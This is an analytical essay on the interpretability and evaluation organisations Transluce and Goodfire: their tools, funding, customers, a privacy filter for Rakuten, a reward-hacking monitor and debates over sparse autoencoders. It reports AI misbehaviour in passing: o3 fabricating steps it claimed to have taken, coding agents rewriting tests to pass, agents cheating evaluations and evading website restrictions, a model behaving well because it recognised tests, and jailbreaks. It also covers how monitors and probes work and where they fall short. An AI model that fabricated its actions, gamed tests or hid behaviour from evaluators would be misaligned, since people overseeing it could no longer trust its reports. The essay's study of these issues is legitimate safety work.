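Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and reported in April 2025 that the model had a persistent tendency to fabricate steps it had supposedly taken to fulfil a user's request. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because a user who believes the model ran a calculation has less reason to check the answer.

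The test is the closest Transluce has come to what the founders' letter described, since outsiders examined an important model before its release and told the public what they found. TechCrunch and Ars Technica covered the report, and Transluce says it drew more views on social media than OpenAI's own announcement of o3. But Transluce doesn't claim that OpenAI delayed or changed the model in response, so the finding may not have affected the decision to release it.

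Testing o3 from outside could show that it made things up, but not whether its activations distinguished invented steps from real ones. If they did, a probe might catch fabrications as they happened. Finding out would take access to those activations, which is a good argument for the interpretability tools Transluce launched with.

The other finding concerns GPT-5.1 Codex, a coding model that scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Both models ran in the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results. Using Docent, Transluce found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of cases, against 29% for the older one. The benchmark's instructions to the model did not mention a time limit. Transluce's summary of the case appears in *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page run by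 the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown.

Transluce concluded that the newer model's lower score came from time-outs rather than worse performance. This is plausible if every time-out counted as a failure. The newer model finished 51 of every 100 attempts and scored 38.5%, so it would have solved about 75% of the attempts it finished. The older model finished 71 of every 100. If it scored 45%, to take an illustrative figure, it would have solved about 63% of those. Under the same assumption, the newer model did better on finished attempts as long as the older one scored below about 54%.

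The newer model's 75% may be inflated, because the attempts it finished may have been the easier ones. Slowness is also a real fault for anyone with a deadline, so "not performance" is a little generous. A stronger test would rerun both models with the time limit stated, or with a longer one. Even so, someone comparing only the two scores would probably have decided that the newer model was worse at programming, and Docent provided a better explanation to test.

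### Who uses the tools

In its funding appeal, Transluce said more than 25 organisations had used Docent. Besides Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it named the AI developer Thinking Machines, the safety organisations METR, Redwood, Apollo and Palisade, the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, and researchers at Princeton and the University of Illinois. It also said SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, had integrated the tool.

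A list of names is better evidence than a count of downloads because any of those organisations could contradict it. But Transluce doesn't say how often each one uses Docent, or whether a whole team relies on it or one employee tried it once. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote under the appeal that Docent "has been influential". Ethan Perez of Anthropic praised Transluce's automated methods for attacking models. Both are well placed to judge, but people with a low opinion of an organisation rarely comment on its fundraising page, so the comments there are likely to be favourable.

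Stars on the software site GitHub, which are roughly bookmarks, are a less useful measure of how widely a tool is used. In August 2026, Transluce's GitHub page showed 251 stars for its toolkit for describing and altering model features and 119 for Docent, even though Docent is the tool with the long list of institutional users.

### Who pays for free tools

Transluce hoped to raise $2 million of its $11 million yearly target through Manifund. It planned to spend about 60% on expanding existing research (including ten times as much computing power), 15% on evaluating new models and urgent risks, and 10% on governance. Goodfire's last funding round would cover Transluce's yearly target for more than thirteen years. Transluce lists Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures among its supporters on its *Our Purpose* page. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and Eric Schmidt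 has also invested in Goodfire.

According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, unconditional personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of the lab's revenue in 2025, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. AI developers themselves paid nothing. Late that year, Transluce was earning about a fifth of its funding, so it must have had other buyers. These presumably included governments, since the lab has worked as a contractor to the EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's rules on general-purpose AI models.

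In 2025, the developers on Docent's list of users adopted the tool without buying it. This helps the tool spread but makes it harder to tell how much it is worth to them. Anthropic's staff did help pay for Docent, but as donors who wanted the lab to exist, not as customers.

Relying on donors also has a drawback for a lab that judges AI developers. Unlike METR, Transluce accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it publishes what share of its funding they provide. It promises that no funder will control what it publishes and that it will disclose any evaluation a developer pays for. When it last updated the policy, it had carried out no such evaluations. These rules should stop a donor from shaping a particular report. But the lab still knows that more than a third of its revenue came from the staff of two companies whose models it studies, and that those donors are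 free to stop giving.

### Has openness led to an industry standard?

Transluce's descriptions of its purpose have changed less than Goodfire's. In 2024 the founders hoped to "drive an industry standard for trustworthy AI", and in June 2026 the lab's stated mission was to advance "an industry standard for responsible deployment" and develop the technology for it. By November 2026 its policy described it as dedicated to independent, transparent and trustworthy evaluations of AI systems. The emphasis has moved from understanding models towards evaluating them, which fits the move from Monitor to Docent, but public accountability has remained prominent.

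The lab has carried out much of the letter's plan, though not strictly in order. It published the neuron descriptions and studied open-weight models in public. For example, it trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that draw out rare behaviour, and found that some open-weight models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. It began working with developers before outsiders had finished vetting its methods, and tested o3 only six months after the lab launched.

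Progress on the standard is harder to judge. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. In December 2025 the forum published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a checklist for independent evaluations. In September 2026 the forum also published an open letter, signed by more than 200 people, calling on all frontier AI companies to embed independent evaluators.

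These are steps towards better outside assessment, but they fall short of what the founders promised in their letter, which was about how developers assess their own models and how society decides which ones are safe to release. AEF-1 sets the conditions under which outsiders work, and an evaluator could meet all of them while using poor tools. A standard also doesn't bind a developer that declines to let evaluators in. The open letter suggests that many of those involved still thought voluntary access was inadequate nearly two years after Transluce began.

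Free tools can't solve that problem, because outsiders mainly lack permission to study the models. Docent is useful to an outsider only if they have transcripts, and Monitor only if they have activations. To test a model before its release, Transluce needs an invitation, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite it back. Transluce has tried to protect itself with its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which commits it to warning developers in advance about serious flaws when a warning is likely to reduce harm, but preserves its freedom to publish. Its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI offers closer access, on terms that have drawn criticism.

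Transluce also does some work that doesn't require developers' permission. In 2026 it began publishing investigations of what AI agents do on the public internet, including a September report on agents that targeted American and Canadian government websites. In October, volunteers writing on its site described attempts by several companies' models to get around website restrictions while taking public benchmarks, though they didn't establish that any attempt had succeeded. This work is close to the public scrutiny that the founders had in mind. In two other cases that month, however, the volunteers could trace what the agents had done but couldn't identify the model or its operator.

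## What has Goodfire sold to companies that run language models?

Goodfire can sell to a company that runs an open-weight model without an invitation from the model's developer. Its first product, Ember, was for such companies. Goodfire has since offered custom research, software for developing models, and a monitor for AI agents.

### Ember

In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, an API that let customers' programs send text over the internet to a Llama model with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, running on Goodfire's servers. Ember returned the model's reply and the features that had been active. Customers could also request a reply with chosen features raised or lowered. With Ember, customers did not have to build their own SAE.

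Customers first had to find the right feature. Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors, describes three methods. Customers could search the feature labels. They could also supply pairs of chats, one showing the behaviour they wanted and one showing what they didn't, and Ember would rank the features that best distinguished the two sets. With Auto Steer, they needed to give only a short instruction, and the tool chose the features and how much to adjust each one.

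Goodfire's main safety example was a defence against jailbreaks. It watched for a pattern of activations that accompanies jailbreaks and raised the model's refusal feature only when the pattern appeared, because raising it all the time would make the model refuse harmless requests too. Goodfire reported drastically better resistance to a standard set of jailbreak prompts, with no loss of performance or speed. Goodfire ran the test itself, and attackers who knew about the defence would presumably look for prompts that didn't set off the detector.

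At a 2025 conference run by AI Engineer, Mark Bissell of Goodfire demonstrated a problem similar to the retailer's. He gave a Llama model his email address and instructed it never to reveal it. The model agreed, then gave out the address as soon as he asked. In Ember, Bissell could select a word of the reply and see which features had been active when the model produced it. AI Engineer's summary presents the demonstration as evidence that an engineer can inspect and change one particular failure, and describes guarantees like those of conventional software as an aspiration.

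Many of Ember's other uses had little to do with safety. Contrary Research lists sorting tweets by sarcasm, switching to a longer prompt when a user asked for code, and pausing the model to insert details of a brand partnership when a Coca-Cola feature became active. Goodfire also built a classifier that judged the sentiment of financial text from three features, such as "business expansion", and was right 75% of the time. That score is modest, but a user could see why the classifier gave each answer because every step compared one named feature with a threshold.

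Goodfire charged for Ember by the token. During the closed trial, the price was $0.18 per million tokens for the smaller model and $0.88 for the larger, according to Goodfire's *Trial Pricing*. Contrary Research later recorded prices of $0.35 and $1.90, and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. At 100 tokens a message, that is 500 messages a minute, which is enough for experiments but tight for a busy website. An organisation that ran the larger model continuously at the limit for 30 days would have used 2.16 billion tokens and paid about $4,100. Unless Goodfire raised the limit for large customers, even a thousand organisations doing this would have brought in less than $50 million a year.

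Goodfire also released the SAEs for both Llama models for free in January 2025, according to Goodfire's *Blog*, so a customer with its own servers could do much of the same work without paying. Goodfire stopped supporting the API in February 2026, fourteen months after launching it. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, a directory entry for software developers, describes the company as consolidating the work into its newer platform, Silico. Goodfire probably dropped the API partly because engineers have to train a new SAE for every new model, so a service tied to two Llama models from 2024 would have lost its appeal as customers moved to newer ones.

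Ember's buyers were mostly paying for control over a model's behaviour, which they could use for safety or for other purposes. In its seed announcement, carried by 01net as *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box*, Goodfire said that interpretability could reduce expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. By April 2025 the company was also telling customers that Ember could improve a model's performance, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025).

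The evidence that industry adopted Ember is thin. Goodfire named three early users: Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which tests models by attacking them. Apollo and Haize already worked on making AI safer, so they were the easiest to persuade. Contrary Research reports that several frontier developers based internal evaluations on Ember, but it names none of them. The public version ran only Llama models, so most of those developers would have needed a private version to study their own models.

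### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten went beyond experiments and used its work with Ember in a live service. Its customers type messages to its AI agents in Japanese and English, and some of those messages contain names, home addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. Rakuten wanted to remove these details before sending the messages to the outside companies whose models it uses. The imaginary retailer had a slightly different worry, that a model would tell one customer where another lives.

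The filter had to miss very little, and because it checked every message, it also had to be fast and cheap to run. The engineers couldn't train it on real customers' data, so they had to train it on messages that a language model had invented and hope that it would work on real ones.

The obvious alternative, an LLM judge, suits this job badly. If Rakuten sent every message to a judge run by another company, it would give that company the data it wanted to protect. Rakuten could run a small open-weight judge on its own servers, but Llama 3.1 8B did poorly when Goodfire tried it in that role.

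Goodfire solved this by using the same small Llama model without having it generate text. The model runs alongside the main one as a "sidecar" and reads each message in chunks of up to 128 tokens. An SAE converts the sidecar's activations at the twelfth layer into strengths for 32,768 features, eight for every number in the activation vector. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote, then labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address, or none of these.

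Because Rakuten controls the sidecar, the filter works even when the main model is closed, which avoids the problem raised by the reader who asked Transluce about GPT-4o. The probe uses Llama's representation of the customer's message, which is enough to spot an address in the text. But it couldn't detect the main model deceiving someone, because it doesn't use that model's activations.

Goodfire and Rakuten tested the probes on invented messages like those used in training, on a mixture that included messages with more realistic formatting, and on real messages from Rakuten. They mainly measured recall, the share of personal details that a filter catches. They counted a match as exact if the probe marked precisely the right tokens, and as partial if it covered at least half of them.

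The SAE probe generalized much better from synthetic messages to real ones than probes trained directly on activations. This surprised Goodfire, because most earlier studies had found no such advantage. Goodfire suspects that the gap between its synthetic messages and the real ones was unusually wide, and that the Japanese text contributed, since Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support Japanese. The SAE probe had no advantage on English text alone. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview, Myra Deng and Bissell discussed cases where SAE features do worse, including detecting personal data.

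The best probe achieved an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. F1 combines recall *R* with precision *P*, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a high score requires both. The gap is a good argument for reading activations, because the small model's internal state contained information that prompting didn't bring out. Still, if precision and recall were both 96%, the filter would miss 40,000 of every million personal details.

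Among the judges that performed about as well as the probe, GPT-5 Mini cost about ten times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. Goodfire's sales page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives the lower figure as 15 times. The comparison with GPT-5 Mini matters more, since a buyer who can get the same accuracy from it has no reason to pay for Opus. The saving comes from using a small model that doesn't have to write an answer, and has little to do with SAEs. Goodfire says that a plain activation probe would save just as much.

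The strongest alternative to the SAE probe was DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that the engineers trained further for this task. It equalled the probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. Goodfire said that customers shouldn't use probes in some situations, but argued that probes are more flexible. Once the sidecar is running, an engineer can add a probe for medical details, for example, with almost no extra computation and without disturbing the existing probes. With DeBERTa, the engineer would have to retrain the model without making it worse at its existing tasks, or run a second model. That flexibility matters more to a company with dozens of rules to enforce than to one that needs a single filter.

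Rakuten, which was paying for privacy at a low running cost, is Goodfire's clearest example of a company adopting its tools. Goodfire's claim to protect "44 million active users" is overstated, though, because that figure counts everyone in Japan who uses any Rakuten service in a month, including people who never write to an agent. The deployment is weaker evidence that practice changed, because a company handling this much personal data would presumably have installed some kind of filter anyway, and it could have used DeBERTa. The developers of the main models also had no reason to do anything differently.

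### Custom research

Engineers from Goodfire and Rakuten built the filter together, and Goodfire sells similar collaborations to other companies. Its research engineers work closely with customers on the customers' own models, and a project can easily cost seven figures, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, which introduces a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. A million-dollar project would bring in as much as one organisation running Ember's larger model at the limit for twenty years.

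Projects like these can also improve Goodfire's tools. Under Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use*, which cover research and field engineering as well as software, customers keep their models and data, while Goodfire keeps the methods and analyses it develops during the work. A technique developed for one customer can therefore help the next. Ho hoped for this kind of benefit when he argued that ordinary commercial work would prepare a company for long-term risks.

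But each project takes up the time of some of the field's few researchers, and if the customers' problems have little to do with safety, this is the drift that Hobbhahn warned about.

Goodfire has said little publicly about who buys this research for language models. Both posts filed under partnerships on its blog in 2025 announced scientific work. A company can have good reasons to keep a supplier secret, especially one that looks for flaws in its product, so the silence isn't strong evidence that no such customers exist. But outsiders can't tell what any such customers wanted or what they changed afterwards.

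### Silico

Silico, which Goodfire announced in April 2026, is partly an answer to the shortage of researchers. It began as an internal tool, and in October 2025 Balsam and two colleagues published a post on what they had learned from using AI agents for interpretability research. The customer connects a model and its data, and Silico's agent plans experiments, runs them and reports the results.

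Suppose the retailer has fine-tuned an open-weight model on old customer chats, and the model now offers refunds too readily. The retailer could ask Silico why. The agent might collect activations from chats that ended in refunds and chats that didn't, compare the active features, and find that the model responds to angry language and ignores the purchase date. The retailer could then add polite requests for valid refunds and angry requests for invalid ones to its training data.

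Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, also offers a "health check" for models. It looks for problems such as undertraining, information bottlenecks (where one part of a model discards information that later parts need) and feature collapse (where the model comes to represent different things in nearly the same way). These faults make a model worse at its job, so even a developer with no interest in safety would want to fix them.

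Silico costs $1,000 per seat per month, or $12,000 a year for one person. The Cognitive Revolution calls it two orders of magnitude cheaper than Goodfire's custom research, which is about right for a single user, since a million-dollar project costs as much as 83 seats for a year. A team of ten would pay $120,000 a year, plus any charges for extra usage, or about an eighth of the price of that project. The customer would also have to rely more on its own judgement. Goodfire said it would soon offer special prices to safety researchers.

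Goodfire mainly sells Silico as a way to build better models. The company promises stronger predictions and good results from less data, and claims that "the same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable". It also sells Silico as a way to diagnose failures before release, but the failures a customer has in mind may be a robot dropping boxes or a chatbot annoying people.

Silico's customers train or fine-tune their own models, so they can use what they learn to change the models themselves, whereas Rakuten's filter leaves the main model unchanged. A company that has paid to find out why its model fails will probably act on the answer, so Silico is more likely than Ember to change what its customers do. But a company will fix the failures it cares about, and using interpretability to guide training might make a model safer, more capable or better at hiding its faults.

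The developers of the most capable models may also hesitate over Silico's standard terms. These give Goodfire a permanent licence to use "workflow data", including users' prompts, the agent's actions and evaluation results, to train and improve the platform. Goodfire can't use the data in a way that identifies the customer or reveals its confidential information, and the licence doesn't normally cover the customer's model or datasets. A developer that guards its training methods closely would probably still want to negotiate, which the terms allow.

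Under the terms, Goodfire also provides Silico "as is" and caps its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A customer with a single seat at the standard price could recover at most about $12,000. Such limits are common in business software, but they mean that Goodfire offers a clean health check as advice and doesn't guarantee safety.

There is some evidence that OpenAI wanted Goodfire's technology for safety reasons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was investigating safety incidents involving its models and hoped Goodfire could help it understand the models' behavior, according to The Information's reporting as relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. The two companies didn't agree on an acquisition. Goodfire's management reportedly thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers could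 be worth more in the long run. If that worked, Goodfire's tools would reach the companies whose models pose the greatest risks, which Ember's public version never did.

### A monitor for agents on Baseten

Many companies that use AI agents don't train or run a model themselves. Baseten runs models for them and says it handles more than a billion model calls a day, according to SVDaily's *Baseten Reels In $1.5 Billion Series F* (2026). It hosts Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Baseten's *Kimi K3* recommends the model for long coding sessions. Customers who use Kimi K3 through Baseten receive only its output. But Baseten has access to the model's activations, so it could offer all of these customers a probe without their having to run a model.

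In October 2026, a probe-based monitor from Goodfire became available to Baseten's customers. It reportedly builds on Goodfire's research into reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and describes probes built to detect it. The paper cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Despite the paper's title, a probe doesn't require a model to know that it is cheating, only that its activations differ when it cheats.

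The reported figures come from 1,500 Kimi K3 sessions, each a single run of an agent on a task. The monitor caught 94% of the bad sessions and wrongly flagged 8.7% of the good ones. It cost $51, while an LLM judge cost $233, or about 4.6 times as much. That saving is much smaller than the one Goodfire advertised for Rakuten.

Those error rates sound good, but how useful an alarm is depends heavily on how common bad sessions are. Suppose a customer runs 10,000 sessions and 1% of them are bad. The monitor would catch 94 of the 100 bad sessions. It would also flag 8.7% of the 9,900 good ones, which is about 861. Of the 955 alarms, only 94 would be real, or roughly one in ten. If *p* is the share of sessions that are bad, the share of alarms that are real is

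0.94*p* / (0.94*p* + 0.087(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to 10,000 sessions.

| Bad sessions | Caught | Good sessions flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 940 | 783 | 55% |
| 100 (1%) | 94 | 861 | 10% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 869 | 1% |

A customer with these results probably wouldn't let the monitor stop an agent automatically, because it would interrupt about one good session in twelve. Reading 955 flagged sessions at five minutes each would take about 80 hours.

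The customer could use the monitor as a first pass and send only the flagged sessions to an LLM judge. At the reported prices, monitoring 10,000 sessions would cost $340 and judging the 955 flagged ones about $148, for a total of $488, compared with about $1,553 for judging all 10,000. The customer would save more than two-thirds of the money but miss the six bad sessions that the probe missed, plus any that the judge wrongly cleared. This is probably the most sensible way to use such a probe, and it means an LLM judge can complement the probe as well as replace it.

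The 94% is also uncertain. If 100 of the 1,500 sessions were bad, for example, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 88% to 97%, and it would be wider if fewer were bad. The figure also depends on who decided which sessions were bad. If an LLM judge did, it measures how often the probe agrees with the judge. It can't show whether the probe catches cheating that the judge would miss, and catching such cheating is the main reason to look inside a model.

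Customers have a commercial reason to want this monitor, because an agent that rewrites the tests delivers broken software that they have paid for. Safety researchers worry about the same behaviour because a more capable agent might cheat in ways that do far more damage. Buyers of the monitor are therefore paying for both performance and safety, more so than Ember's buyers or Rakuten were.

Baseten could also spread the tool quickly, because one agreement makes it available to many companies. But customers who switch it on may not be able to do much about what they learn. According to SVDaily, leading AI application companies spend 30% to 50% of their model budgets on custom models and models they have trained further. Those companies could use the alarms to retrain their models. A customer who rents the standard Kimi K3 can discard a bad session or switch to another model, but Moonshot AI,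 which could fix the behaviour for everyone, would learn of the problem only if Baseten or its customers reported it.

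## Do the tools beat simpler methods and what AI developers build themselves?

Goodfire mostly compares its probes with LLM judges, which cost more to run, but its customers have options cheaper than LLM judges. An engineer can train a plain linear probe without an SAE, rewrite the model's prompt, or fine-tune the model by training it a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. The largest AI developers also have their own interpretability researchers. Goodfire's tools make AI safer only to the extent that they work better than what customers would otherwise use.

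### SAEs against simpler methods

Much of the early excitement about SAEs came from findings like Anthropic's in May 2024, when its researchers identified millions of features in a Claude Sonnet model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They also changed the model's replies by strengthening or weakening features. But according to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), the researchers couldn't estimate how many features the model had and didn't know how they would tell when they had found them all. Finding them all might have taken more computing power than training the model.

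SAEs did worse on practical tasks. In early 2025, the benchmark AxBench compared methods for steering a model and for detecting concepts in its activations. Ordinary prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. The best detectors were simple methods, such as comparing average activations with and without the concept. SAEs weren't competitive at either task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that plain probes beat SAEs at spotting harmful requests, and it scaled back its SAE research. Astral Codex Ten reached a similar conclusion about attempts to use SAEs for lie detection and other practical work.

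One likely reason is that an SAE loses information. The rebuilt vector *ĥ* never matches the original exactly, so *h* = *ĥ* + *e*, where *e* is whatever the SAE left out. A linear probe trained on *h* computes

*w · h* = *w · ĥ* + *w · e*

whereas a probe trained on the SAE's features gets nothing from the second term. If some of the evidence that a message contains an address lies in *e*, the SAE has discarded it before the probe starts. This is most likely for rare concepts, because an SAE learns to rebuild typical text and gains little from a feature it hardly ever uses.

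SAE probes can still beat plain probes when the training examples are few or differ from the real data. A plain probe may learn quirks of its examples, such as the tidy formatting of invented messages. SAE features are learned from a much larger body of ordinary text, so they are less likely to reflect those quirks. That would explain why Rakuten's SAE probe, trained on invented messages, generalised to real ones better than plain probes did, although the fine-tuned DeBERTa model did at least as well.

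*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, by researchers at OpenAI, is also more favourable. They found that asking a model about a text was a reasonable baseline, but that probes could do much better with enough labelled examples. They preferred to give the model a description of the task and then probe its activations when extra computation was available, and found that SAE-based probes beat plain ones when it wasn't. Whether SAEs are the better choice therefore depends on how much data and computation a customer has, and someone selling them should be able to say which case the customer is in.

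By 2026, researchers were also asking whether SAE features were much better units than the neurons they were supposed to replace. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, noted that earlier work had suggested SAE features have cleaner single meanings but had not supported this with a quantitative comparison. Another group trained SAEs on networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and concluded that the usual summary scores are often not enough to tell whether an SAE has found anything complex that the model learned.

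Some of the strongest evidence came from a paper by Transluce's two founders and colleagues at Stanford. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a set of features as an SAE does. The team used this result to trace circuits, the connected parts of a model that together produce an output, directly through its neurons. If the result holds on the largest models, a developer could skip training an SAE for each one.

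SAEs still have one clear advantage in that they don't need labelled examples. A probe finds only what an engineer already suspects, whereas an SAE may find a pattern that nobody thought to look for. The retailer that worries about home addresses should probably start with a plain probe, but an SAE might be worth trying if the retailer wants to know what else its model picked up from old customer chats. Researchers disagree about how much of interpretability's value comes from finding such unexpected patterns.

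### Cammarata's claim that neurons are already readable

Goodfire's Nick Cammarata made a more ambitious claim than Arora and colleagues did. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argued that most neurons in large models have one main meaning, and that he and others had misread the evidence against this.

Part of that evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. He said he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.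 In a revision on 30 October, he clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

He explains most of the remaining untidiness by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related things as the model trains. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron mixed two unrelated things. In another model, a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" also responded to strings of apparent gibberish in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found that they contained words with "pr".

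Cammarata's main numbers come from three counts. The oldest is from a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the project counted an explanation as successful if it captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations. Only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons qualified. Cammarata has since re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model with modern AI tools. He has also audited Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, where he counted "poles", the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity, which can respond to different things.

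| Model | What he counted | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | An explanation captured over half the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles (preliminary audit) | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

In Qwen, he classified another 7% of poles as having two related jobs and 2 to 4% as not yet understood. He reported similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and promised details in a companion paper.

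The sample of 500 is large enough, since the margin of error on 70% is about four percentage points either way if the sample was random. The larger problem is that the standard changed between the rows. In 2023, an explanation had to predict how strongly a neuron would respond, whereas in 2026 the neuron only had to have one main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, admired the work but pointed out that the field had not made an "apples-to-apples jump" from 1.7% to 90%.

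The last two rows aren't directly comparable either, because they describe different models and different units. A neuron that responds to addresses at one pole and recipes at the other has two meanings, though each pole has only one. If 90% of poles have one main meaning and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles would have one main meaning in 81% of neurons (0.9²), which is much closer to the 70% for GPT-2 XL.

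### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples mixed meanings. HeadTopics notes that the percentages depend on where Cammarata set the thresholds.

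*NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much the definition matters. It uses several AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into separate conditions and group similar ones. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an unrefined version of the method found about five groups of meanings per neuron. Cammarata might well count some of those groups as offshoots of one function. Neither count is wrong, but predicting when a neuron will fire requires all the groups.

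People who look for a common theme can also usually find one. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things. They seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. The example shows how a neuron's responses might have a logic that isn't obvious at first, but also how easily an ingenious person could invent a theme for unrelated things. Testing predictions helps tell the difference. If the neuron detects Italian products, it should respond to Italian espresso machines and ignore Swiss watches. The V-shape explanation has passed some tests of this kind, since round shapes push that neuron the other way.

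A readable, broadly correct explanation can also leave a lot out. Choi and colleagues' descriptions of Llama's neurons scored 0.61 on average. If that score is an ordinary correlation, a typical description accounts for about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activity (0.61²).

Nanda's other objection matters more for safety. He argues that even if every neuron had a clear label, it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because neurons work in combination. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The 2 to 4% of poles left unexplained are also a problem. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 40,000 to 80,000 would be unexplained, and a developer who wants to rule out hidden deception can't assume that none of them is involved.

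Cammarata anticipated part of this. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every answer constrains the others, and he expects larger models to be easier to read because their neurons are narrower. He also thinks "deception" is probably made of smaller parts, which researchers would miss if they looked for a single deception signal. On this view, mapping the whole network could be easier than finding the one piece that matters. He calls his strongest claim, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative". His argument is a good reason to expect mapping to get easier, but it doesn't give developers a way to judge when a map is complete enough to trust.

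The public reaction was more extreme than the essay. Ball wrote that the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, though he concedes in his longer article that Cammarata "may well not be right". Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that the excitement came largely from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while many researchers in the field thought the essay was merely fine. The specialists' view deserves more weight, particularly while the companion paper and peer review are still to come.

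If Cammarata is even mostly right, the consequences for Goodfire are mixed. The company built its first product on SAEs, which are meant to untangle superposition, and Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* credits Ho's team with having done so. Cammarata now argues that there was much less to untangle. Readable neurons would speed up Goodfire's work on each new model, but also the work of its competitors and of developers' own teams. Goodfire deserves credit for publishing an argument against its own earlier method.

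### What AI developers do for themselves

Anthropic has one of the largest public records of interpretability research on its own models. After finding millions of features in 2024, its researchers published detailed studies of how Claude reaches its answers. One diagram, reproduced by Willison, traces how the model finds the opposite of "small" in English, Chinese and French. Amodei argues that this research matters because developers who can't see inside their models can't predict or rule out behaviour such as deception, and struggle to find firm evidence that the danger is real.

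In July 2026, Anthropic reported a structure inside Claude called J-space, which Boykey Sidley (2026) described in *Crossed Wires* as an unplanned "mental workspace". Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* reports an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time. The model wrote only the numbers, so the researchers had to look at its layers to see what else was going on.

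Anthropic has also used interpretability to check a safety assessment. Its researchers put Claude Mythos Preview in situations where cheating was tempting, and suspected it was behaving well because it recognised the tests. They trained a linear probe to detect that recognition during the experiments. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), the probe found signs of recognition between 8% and 17% of the time. The researchers then suppressed the recognition to see how the model would behave without it.

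Anthropic looked inside a powerful model because it didn't trust the model's behaviour in a test, which is close to how the founders of Goodfire and Transluce hoped interpretability would be used. But Anthropic did the work in-house with a simple probe, which Astral Codex Ten calls "the dumbest possible technique". A good engineer can train a probe quickly. It is harder to get the activations and invent the right test situations, and the developer is usually best placed to do both.

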